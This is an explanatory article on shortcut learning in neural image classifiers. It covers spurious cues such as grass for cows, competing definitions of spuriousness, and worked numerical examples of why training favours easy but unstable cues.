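# Shortcut learning and spurious cues in neural vision models

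## What an image classifier learns and how it is tested

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a model gets the right answers using a rule that stops working when the images change. A network may correctly label photographs of cows by relying on the grass around them, and then miss a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays largely by identifying which hospital had made the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and combining that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. It did much worse on scans from hospitals that were not in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 review by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, describes both cases and groups many such failures under one name.

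A cue is any property of an image that a person or model can use to identify the image's class. The shape of a cow is a core cue because it belongs to the animal. Researchers usually call the grass around it a spurious cue, though they disagree about exactly what "spurious" means.

### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with every entry between 0 and 255. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that turns those numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

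The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, called the bias. In symbols, the scores are *Wx + b*, where *x* is the list of pixels, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of biases. The slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, work this through for a picture of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1, so the cat score is

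0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The same arithmetic with other weights gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship", so the classifier labels the picture "dog". If the picture shows a cat, the weights are bad and training has to change them.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the right class scores low compared with the others. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

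*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the average loss on a batch of training images and *η* sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. In the four-pixel example, the second cat weight changes most because its pixel is the brightest. The procedure includes no definition of a cat, so any pattern of pixel values that correlates with the label can gain weight.

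Neural networks stack many layers of this kind, with a simple non-linear step between them, so that later layers respond to combinations of what earlier layers pick out. In a fully connected network every unit takes in the whole output of the layer before. Three other designs matter more in current vision:

- A convolutional network slides a small patch of weights, a filter, over all positions in the image, so that the same weights respond to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. ResNet-50, with fifty layers, is the standard specimen.
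- A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Every token can draw on every other token from the first layer onwards, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another early.
- A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Most join an image network, often a vision transformer, to a language model, which brings along whatever it learned from text about how the world usually looks.

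### Why the usual test leaves the rule open

Before training, researchers set aside a random part of their labelled images. After training, they count how many of these held-out images the model classifies correctly. This test is designed to detect whether the model has memorised its training images, and it does so well. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, has been the main benchmark of this kind.

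Because the split is random, training images and held-out images come from the same distribution, call it *P*. What the test estimates is the expected loss of a rule *f* on that distribution:

*R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(x,y)∼P</sub>[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

where *x* is an image, *y* its true label and ℓ the loss on a single case. Now take two rules that give the same answer on every image *P* can produce. Their expected loss is identical. More held-out images will not separate them, however many one collects, and neither will more training images from the same source. The two rules may still disagree on every image from anywhere else. Real rules seldom agree so perfectly, but the difficulty remains if they merely make errors equally often.

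In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights, among other things. On held-out images, the copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test was little or no guide to its rank on the pixelated one. Even on the ordinary images, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time. These results show that the held-out score did not determine which cues a copy used, but they do not identify those cues.

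In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) generated pictures of faces and altered one feature at a time. When a classifier was meant to detect glasses, changing the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer. Among models with high accuracy, they found that convolutional networks tended to rely on local traits that occur together with the target, while transformers tended to rely on global conditions such as the surroundings. The two types of network were also trained differently, so their designs may not explain the difference.

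A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it classifies in use. Telling apart two rules that are equally accurate on held-out images requires testing under a shift that makes their predictions differ.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated shortcut learning with a toy dataset in which each image contains a white star or a white moon. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network with three layers, trained on these images, classified new images with the same arrangement very well. When the experimenters broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing because it had learned to sort the images by position.

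Even the one-layer classifier described above could classify the images by position. If every pixel in the two "star" quarters has a positive weight and every pixel in the two "moon" quarters has a negative one, the sum is positive for any white object in a star quarter, whatever its outline. A rule based on shape, by contrast, has to respond to an outline wherever it appears in the image.

Counting white pixels is a third rule that works, because the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules fit the training images and pass the held-out test. In *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the work in The Gradient, three of the researchers conclude that there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape to position. The data provide no such reason, but a network's design and the way it learns can still favor one rule over another.

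A changed test set exposes reliance on a cue only if it breaks the link between that cue and the class, and someone has to think of the cue first. Moving the objects exposes the position rule, but a rule that counts white pixels would still pass. Varying the objects' sizes exposes the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule.

A convolutional network can take the position shortcut, although a footnote in the review says that its design prevents this. The footnote's argument is that the network applies the same filter everywhere, and a final step that keeps only the largest or the average response discards where the response came from. But Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, put an identical patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network with a single convolutional layer to tell the two positions apart, which it did perfectly.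 The network gets this information from the image's edges. A filter can respond off-centre, so its response to an object near one border falls outside the image and is lost, while its response to the same object near the opposite border is kept. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, found position information in ordinary networks that had learned only to name objects. A small module added to the inner layers of one such network could reconstruct a map of left-to-right position that correlated at 0.93 with the true one, compared with 0.01 when the same module used the raw images. The review's milder remark elsewhere, that convolution makes position harder to use, still stands.

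Position also matters in photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, shrank them to a quarter of the frame's width and pasted them back onto their own backgrounds. ResNet-50 recognised 38.6% of them in the centre and 32.5% in a corner. Size had a larger effect, with 65.9% of centred objects recognised at half the frame's width. The network is less accurate on arrangements that were rare in its training pictures, but position does not reveal the class here as it does with the stars.

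In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) describe a closer counterpart to the stars and moons that uses real photographs. They gave each ImageNet class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, and varied the share of images that carried their class's setting. The compression leaves traces that are nearly invisible to people. As the share rose, a ResNet-50 did better on test images compressed by the same scheme. Its performance on the original test images held steady while the link was weak, then fell. Two vision transformers became sensitive to compression in a similar way. The link was artificial and far stronger than the one in unmodified ImageNet, where the association between class and compression is 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is best read as showing what networks do with such a cue when it is available.

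### Four levels of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues use the toy example to sort decision rules into nested levels, each a subset of the one before. The first level contains all possible rules, most of which solve nothing. The second contains the rules that fit the training images, the third those that also pass the held-out test, and the fourth those that also carry over to shifted images as people intend. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but does not carry over to shifted images in this way.

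| Kind of rule | Example with stars and moons | Training images | Held-out images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Look up each training picture in a stored list | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by position | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails when position changes |
| Intended | Go by shape | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

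The last column is the difficult one. In the journal version of the review, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define the intended solution as a rule that does well on all *relevant* shifted tests. The word "relevant" matters because some shifted tests, such as pure white noise, have no right answer, so failing them doesn't count against a rule. They also acknowledge that which rule is intended depends on who is judging, and that for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down. Everyone expects a model to tell stars from moons by shape, but it is less obvious which properties of a scan it should use to detect pneumonia. A doctor might be glad of a model that used one no doctor had noticed.

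### The rats that smelled the paint

Psychologists saw this problem in animals long before it appeared in neural networks. In an experiment at Oxford, rats learned to find their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be using small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. When the experimenters controlled for the odour, the rats could no longer tell the walls apart.

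The story is poorly documented. The psychologist Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of Geirhos and colleagues in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019, but they cite no published report. The pattern is familiar in the field, where it is called unintended cue learning, and the parallel with the stars and moons is close. Colour and odour always went together in the original maze, so the rats' success could not show which cue they were using until they were tested in a maze that separated the two.

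Comparative psychologists have a rule, set down by Lloyd Morgan in 1903, that they should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. The review applies this rule to machines. If a shortcut would account for a high score, the score is not evidence of a higher ability such as recognising objects. This is a sound way to judge evidence, but the model may still have the ability.

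Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, a name borrowed from animal psychology. Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact responding to its questioners' body language. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) criticizes the field's still unsettled terminology, and its own title uses three terms.

Three questions remain. Why do models learn shortcuts when a better rule may fit the training images equally well? How can a test reveal which cue a model depends on, if accuracy on held-out images cannot? By what standard does a learned cue count as reliable? Grass does indicate cows in most photographs of cows, but a rule that relies on it will be right most of the time in some places and hardly ever in others. Philosophers have long asked the same kind of question about human perception and belief.

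## When a visual cue counts as spurious

Researchers call a cue spurious for different reasons. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) recorded why each of 287 papers treated certain correlations as a problem. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to hold in new data. Other reasons were that the correlation is irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it harms someone (80, 28%), and that a person would not use the cue (53, 18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 (4%) appealed to causation, which statisticians use to define "spurious".

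### Causes

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, so the link comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon determines both how bright the nights are and how far the sea rises and falls, but lighting up the night would not move the water. A camera on a dark coast could still help predict the tidal range, and it would remain useful as long as the moon keeps to its orbit. The brightness of the night is a spurious cue by the causal definition, but someone forecasting tides has no reason to avoid it.

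With images, the direction of the causal link also matters. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats the class as one of the causes of the image, which is natural because a photograph shows a cow's outline as a result of the animal being a cow. If only causes of the class were acceptable, every visual cue would be spurious. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a test set for image classifiers, avoids this by defining a feature as non-causal if it often occurs with the class but neither causes it nor results from it.

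Grass is still a difficult case, since farmers put an animal on grass because it is a cow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, handles a similar case by assuming that a bird's characteristics cause both its habitat and its label, which makes the link between habitat and label spurious. If we assume instead that the class causes the habitat, the link is not spurious. A set of photographs can rarely show which assumption is right, because nobody has intervened on anything in it. This may be why so few papers use the causal definition.

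### Relevance to the task

The same survey also defines spurious correlations formally, without reference to causes. A task maps a set of input features to a target feature, such as the name of an animal. The subset *F*<sub>relevant</sub> contains the input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation *c*(*f*<sub>i</sub>, *f*<sub>j</sub>), measured from 0 to 1, is spurious if *f*<sub>j</sub> is the target and *f*<sub>i</sub> is not in *F*<sub>relevant</sub>. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

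Whether a cue counts as spurious does not depend on how strongly it correlates with the class. An earlier survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defined a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class. That definition excludes cues that accompany the class in every training image, as position does with the stars and moons, even though these are the cues a model is most likely to rely on.

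The formal definition is weak because someone has to supply the list of relevant features. Researchers who work on photographs usually list the parts of the object. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts an attribute as core if it is always part of the object's definition, and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) gives an otter's fur as an example. By that standard, a cat's fur is also a core cue. But *Spuriosity Rankings* also describes a spurious cue as one that can be absent from images of the class and present in images of other classes. Some cats are hairless and most dogs have fur, so a cat's fur fits the descriptions of both a core cue and a spurious one.

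The list of labels can also determine what is relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph, labeled "tench", of a person showing off a fish they caught. ImageNet has labels for sturgeon and scuba divers but none for anglers, so only the fish is relevant. If the list included anglers, the person would matter just as much.

### Correlations in the world and correlations from sampling

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also separates spurious correlations by where they come from. A world-induced correlation would appear even in a perfectly representative set of images. For example, cows would often appear on grass because they spend much of their time there. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people gathered the images. If every picture of a water bird in a collection carries the photographer's signature and no picture of a land bird does, the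 signature is correlated with water birds only in that collection. People sometimes plant such a correlation on purpose, to sabotage a model or to mark who owns it.

Better sampling removes the signature problem, but a larger and more faithful collection of cow pictures will still reproduce the link with grass. A model that relies on the signature loses its cue as soon as it is used on pictures from another source, while a model that relies on grass will be right about most cows and make its errors on the few that stand elsewhere. Its average accuracy can stay high for years, which makes the fault harder to notice.

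### Stability across environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious if it is not expected to hold in the future as it did in the past. In the paper's example, pictures of cows come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. The difference is evidence that being on pasture is not a fixed property of cows. Researchers normally lose this evidence because they pool and shuffle their images before splitting them.

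A small numerical example of theirs shows why training can favour an unstable cue. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be a random quantity with variance σ². Let *Y*, the thing to predict, be *X*<sub>1</sub> plus noise of variance σ², and let *X*<sub>2</sub> be *Y* plus noise of variance 1. Environments differ in σ². The best prediction of *Y* from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is always 1 × *X*<sub>1</sub>. The best multiplier for *X*<sub>2</sub> alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when it is 20. Given both, the best linear prediction is

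*Ŷ* = *X*<sub>1</sub>/(σ² + 1) + σ²*X*<sub>2</sub>/(σ² + 1),

so at σ² = 10 the weights are about 0.09 and 0.91. Ordinary training leans almost entirely on *X*<sub>2</sub> because it is the less noisy guide. If *X*<sub>2</sub> then sticks at one million in some new environment, the prediction is wrong by about 900,000, while a rule that uses only *X*<sub>1</sub> carries on as before. *X*<sub>2</sub> is an effect of *Y*, so it has a real causal link with the target and is unstable all the same. With moonlight and tides it is the other way about: the link is stable but not causal.

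It is hard to say which environments should count under this definition. Arjovsky and colleagues mention, as an extreme case, environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. As Bell and Wang point out, no cue works under every possible distribution of images, so requiring complete stability would make every cue spurious. They also found that researchers rarely specify where a correlation has to hold. Whether a cue counts as spurious may depend on whether it is tested on pictures from another city or from another continent.

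*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on software that picks a solving method for a given problem, defines spurious features using two distributions, one for training and one for deployment. A feature is spurious if, in training, it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature gives, but in deployment it adds none. This definition is precise, but oddly it excludes position, the cue that the network actually used in the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the class there, so position adds no information once the shape is known.

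An unstable cue may still be worth using. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a method that first classifies images from a new environment by stable cues, such as shape. It then uses these predictions as rough labels to learn how the unstable cue, such as colour, relates to the class in that environment, so nobody has to label the new images by hand. The method requires the stable and unstable cues to be independent of each other within each class.

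### Intentions and harms

A designer may also object to a cue because a person would not rely on it. That can't be the whole objection to backgrounds, because people use context too. They recognise objects faster in the expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but their answers suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing. *Spawrious* draws the line where a cue is enough by itself for a network to predict the class when the object is absent, as when a network reports grazing sheep on an empty green hillside.

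Human vision is a less definite standard than it seems. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research has used participants from Western, educated and rich societies, and that some findings about visual perception differed substantially in other societies.

A cue can also count as spurious because relying on it could do harm. Most nurses worldwide are women, so an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman follows a correlation that is stable for now, but people can reasonably object that it reinforces a stereotype. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and models trained to label hair colour tend to pick up on gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang think that using gender to predict hair colour is unlikely to do much harm.

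The table applies the five definitions to the hard cases.

| Case | No causal link | Irrelevant to the task | Unstable | Not intended | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass as a sign of a cow | Depends on the causal diagram | Spurious if the task is to name the animal | Spurious if cows elsewhere matter | Fine as a hint, not as the whole rule | Only if errors hurt someone |
| Fur as a sign of a cat | Not spurious | Not spurious, on most accounts | Holds in photographs, fails in line drawings | Fine as a hint, not as the whole rule | Not spurious |
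| Moonlight as a sign of the tide | Spurious | Not spurious if the task is to forecast | Not spurious | Depends on the forecaster | Not spurious |
| Being a woman as a sign of a nurse | Depends on the causal diagram | Spurious | Not spurious for now | Depends on the designer | Spurious |

No column has a sensible answer in every row. Stability works best when the aim is accurate prediction, but it does not help with the nurse example, where the complaint is not about accuracy.

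### A cue's validity and its use

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for both a fact about the world and a fact about the model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, distinguished the two. A cue's "ecological validity", or more plainly cue validity, is its correlation with what the perceiver is trying to judge. Its "utilization", or cue use, is its weight in the perceiver's judgement. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate this with guessing a stranger's age. Hair colour, skin, posture and clothing each correlate with age to some degree, and an observer relies on each to some degree, but the two degrees need not match.

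Brunswik measured both the validity of a cue and a person's use of it outside the laboratory. An assistant stopped a student at various moments of her day, asked her to estimate the size and distance of whatever she was looking at, and then measured them. Over 93 such situations, the size of an object's image on her eye had a validity of 0.08 as a sign of distance, and her use of it was 0.11. Without the objects under 10 centimetres, the validity was −0.34 and her use −0.47, so objects with larger images now tended to be nearer, and she tended to judge them nearer. The validity of a cue therefore depends on the set of situations, and changing the set can reverse its sign.

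Brunswik thought that a well-adjusted perceiver would rely most on the most valid cues, but he suspected that people rely on social stereotypes more than their validity warrants. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes a mathematical model in which a person's reliance on each cue moves closer to its validity with experience. The model fits choices and response times from two earlier experiments well. An image classifier's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed after training, so it does not rely less on grass when grass stops being informative.

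In these terms, a model takes a shortcut when it relies heavily on a cue that is valid in the training images but not in the images it is later used on. The cue can be a real feature of the object, as when a network recognises cats by their fur alone. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network's mistake is to treat one attribute as the whole definition. Fur may work well enough if users only show the network ordinary photographs, but relying on it is a shortcut if they also want the network to recognise drawings of cats.

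### Cows and camels in numbers

Suppose 950 of 1,000 cows stand on grass, and 50 of 1,000 camels do. Expressed as a probability, the validity of grass as a cue for cows is 0.95, because 950 of the 1,000 animals on grass are cows. A rule that labels every animal on grass a cow and every other animal a camel is right about 950 cows and 950 camels, or 95% of the animals.

In another region, half the cows and half the camels stand on grass. Of 1,000 animals on grass, 500 are cows, so the validity is 0.5. The rule correctly classifies 500 of the 1,000 cows and 500 of the 1,000 camels, so its accuracy is also 50%, the same as a coin toss. The rule's use of grass has not changed, because its answer depends entirely on the background in both regions.

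Validity can fall while the rule's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the animals keep their original habits but there are only 100 cows to 1,000 camels. Then 95 cows and 50 camels stand on grass, so an animal on grass is a cow with probability 95/145, or about 0.66. The rule still classifies 95% of the animals correctly, but about a third of its "cow" answers are now wrong. Validity in this sense depends on how common each class is as well as on where the animals stand.

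Cue use is harder to measure than validity because a classifier's answers can correlate with a cue it ignores. For example, a perfect classifier that goes by shape and ignores the background would still give answers that have a correlation of 0.9 with grass on the original 2,000 animals, because the cows themselves have that correlation with grass. As with the stars and moons, we need images that separate the two cues to distinguish this classifier from the background-only rule.

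Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) build this separation into a definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They give each pair of images a score of 1 if the model gives both the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the true labels match. For pairs that show the same animal on different backgrounds, the background-only rule always gives different answers even though the labels match, so its average score is −1. For pairs that show different animals on the same background, it always gives the same answer even though the labels differ, so its average is +1. The "shortcut bias" of background relative to shape is half the difference between these averages, which is 1 for the background-only rule and 0 for the shape classifier.

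This definition rightly ties a shortcut to a particular model, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature. But they count as a feature any property with as many values as there are classes, including one that nobody could name or see in the image. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether a model relies on something as recognisable as grass.

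### When the purpose changes

If a cue is spurious only relative to a purpose, the same model can suit one user and mislead another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this by changing the task to sorting bird pictures by habitat, which makes the background relevant and the bird's own features spurious. No algorithm can therefore identify spurious cues from images and labels alone, so someone has to specify what the model is for and where it will be used.

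Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder. This is true of the choice of purpose, but not of everything else involved. Once someone has fixed the task and the environment, grass indicates a cow with a definite probability, such as 0.95 or 0.5, regardless of what anyone expects. How much a given model relies on grass is also a fact about that model. A designer and a user who want different things from the model can still agree on both numbers.

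The choice of environment also matters for tests. Brunswik criticized experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one, because hardly any cue in nature is so dependable. Holleman and colleagues explain that he proposed defining the situations a result is supposed to cover and then sampling from them. A test set with half of the cows on grass and half on sand is artificial in the opposite way. It is useful for testing whether a model uses the background, but a farmer should not expect the same error rate in practice.

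## Why training favours some cues and what happens to the others

When two cues both indicate the class, training can give more weight to the less valid one if a network can extract it more easily. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this ease of extraction availability, and they call a cue's validity in the training images predictivity. A field of grass is more available than a distant cow because it fills more of the picture, and an average colour is more available than an outline because it takes less computation.

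Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately by building artificial examples from two numbers, a core cue and a shortcut. A cue's predictivity was the probability that its sign matched the label (+1 or −1). They spread both numbers over 100 input values and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. The best possible classifier may use both cues, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

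When the core cue and the shortcut were each right 90% of the time but the shortcut was stronger, networks relied too much on the shortcut. They still did so when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong, and this over-reliance grew as the researchers added layers. A test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two cues, gave a similar result. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger object even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

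### Two features in numbers

A classifier with only two inputs shows how size can matter. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature equals *y*, and the shortcut feature equals 3*y*, so both are perfect guides but the shortcut is three times as large. The classifier computes the score

*s* = *w*<sub>core</sub> · *x*<sub>core</sub> + *w*<sub>short</sub> · *x*<sub>short</sub>

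and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The margin of an image is *y* times its score. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the answer is further from changing.

Suppose every training image must have a margin of at least 1, so that *w*<sub>core</sub> + 3*w*<sub>short</sub> ≥ 1. The weights that meet this condition with the smallest sum of squares are 0.1 on the core feature and 0.3 on the shortcut, which give a sum of 0.1. Using the core feature alone would take a weight of 1, with a square ten times as large. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same proportions even without a penalty on large weights, because every step adds three times as much to the shortcut's weight as to the core's.

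A cow whose shortcut feature has flipped to −3 gets a score of 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the classifier labels it "camel". The core feature has some weight, but too little to offset the shortcut.

Hermann and colleagues nevertheless found that linear models were nearly unbiased. Their result differs because of the data. Here both features are always right, so many combinations of weights fit the training images, and the size of the features determines which one training finds. In their data, each cue was sometimes wrong and the classes overlapped, so only one combination was best. Tripling a feature then only divides its best weight by three. Adding one hidden layer of non-linear units to their models was enough to produce a bias.

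### When a few images break the correlation

Suppose the shortcut feature points the wrong way in 5% of the training images. A rule with a margin of at least 1 everywhere must now satisfy two conditions:

*w*<sub>core</sub> + 3*w*<sub>short</sub> ≥ 1 and *w*<sub>core</sub> − 3*w*<sub>short</sub> ≥ 1.

Adding them gives *w*<sub>core</sub> ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that work are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut. Because of the exceptions, the shortcut doesn't help any rule that must fit every image.

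Training starts in a different direction. A common loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>) for an image with margin *m*. When both weights are zero, every image affects the first step equally, so that step changes the shortcut weight 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 times as much as the core weight. With a step size of 1, the core weight becomes 0.5 and the shortcut weight 1.35. An exception then has a margin of 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, so the classifier gets it badly wrong.

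At the second step, the ordinary images already have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, so the exceptions account for about 83% of the gradient on the core weight. The shortcut weight falls to 1.23. But the classifier doesn't get the exceptions right until the 23rd step, when the core weight is about 1.87 and the shortcut weight is about 0.61.

After that, the core weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, reaching about 6 after a thousand steps and 13 after a million. The shortcut weight levels off near 0.49 instead of falling to zero. The shortcut's share of the total weight therefore shrinks towards zero, but in practice training stops long before it gets there.

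### Exceptions that a network memorises

An image classifier can also fit the exceptions by memorising them. Every photograph has thousands of pixels, so it contains some pattern that no other photograph shares, and a large network can learn to associate that pattern with the correct label.

Suppose the two-feature example has 100 training images, five of them exceptions, and each image also has a private pattern of size 10. The old weights of 0.1 and 0.3 give each exception a margin of −0.8, so it needs another 1.8 to reach a margin of 1. A weight of 0.18 on its private pattern adds that amount. The squares of all the weights then sum to 0.1 + 5 × 0.18² = 0.262, far less than the 1 that the core feature would need alone. The rule with the smallest weights therefore no longer relies on the core feature alone. A new exception's private pattern has no weight, so its margin is still −0.8.

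The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on nine small sets of images, most with only eight training images in each rare combination of class and shortcut. On seven of the nine, the network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rare combinations. Its accuracy on new images from the combination where it did worst ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. In one of these sets, the task was to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Accuracy on the worst combination was 100% on training images and 1.8% on test images.

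The number of exceptions may therefore matter as well as their share. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on random subsets of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds whose background, land or water, matches their type 95% of the time. A random subset keeps roughly the same share of mismatched birds but contains fewer of them. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) fell substantially. Choosing subsets with a weaker link between bird and background did not reliably help.

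### Colour before shape

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple rules when more complex ones fit the data equally well. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested which cue networks rely on when all are equally predictive. They used drawings of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training images, all four cues changed together, so any one could identify the three classes perfectly. The test images mixed the cues, for example by giving an object the colour of one class and the shape of another.

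Three types of network relied mainly on colour. Their accuracy on the mixed images was near 100% when colour counted as the right answer. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored 33.3%, chance level with three classes, when any other cue counted as the right answer. A small convolutional network also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on scale.

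They then estimated how complex each cue was by training convolutional networks of different widths to classify by that cue alone. The measure was the number of weights a network needed to get the training error below 1%:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the order of preference, which Scimeca and colleagues explain using a result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability that such a network computes a function *f* is at most about 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*)+*b*</sup>, where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. Far more settings of the weights should therefore produce a colour rule than an orientation rule, so training is more likely to reach a colour rule.

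A further experiment supported this. The researchers took networks that classified by one cue, disturbed their weights by a random amount and retrained them on the images in which all cues agree. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had used another cue drifted towards colour. However, shape withstood larger disturbances than scale, which reverses their order in the table. Training also does not pick weights at random, so the formula makes the preference plausible but does not prove it.

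The result was less extreme for photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so they were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

### How fast a network learns a cue and how much weight it ends up with

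The cue a network learns first does not necessarily dominate at the end of training. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse the order of learning and the final dominance separately. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, is a table of how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. For very wide networks, this table hardly changes during training. The network's error then splits into independent parts, and with a squared-error loss, part *i* shrinks in proportion to *e*<sup>−*ηλ*<sub>i</sub>*t*</sup>, where *η* is the step size, *t* is the time and *λ*<sub>i</sub> is a number calculated from the table. The larger *λ*<sub>i</sub> is, the faster the network learns that part.

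Lim and colleagues work this out for linear networks and images that fall into clusters, such as land birds on land. In the simplest case the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another. Let a cluster hold a share *π* of the images, let its centre lie at distance *μ* from the origin, and let *v* be the average variance within clusters. Then

*λ* = *v* + *πμ*² and final weight = *πμ*/(*v* + *πμ*²),

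leaving aside the sign of the weight. As an example, take a large cluster with 47.5% of the images and a small one with 2.5%, both with *μ* = 1.

| Variance within clusters | *λ*, large cluster | *λ*, small cluster | Final weight, large | Final weight, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.475 | 1.025 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

When the images in each cluster are nearly identical, the network learns the large cluster 18 times as fast, but both clusters end up with almost equal weight. When the images vary a lot, the network learns both at similar speeds, but the final weights differ by a factor of 13. Real photographs vary a lot within any such cluster, so a shortcut that most of them share can keep its influence after training. Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias assumes very little variation, an assumption that Lim and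 colleagues consider risky.

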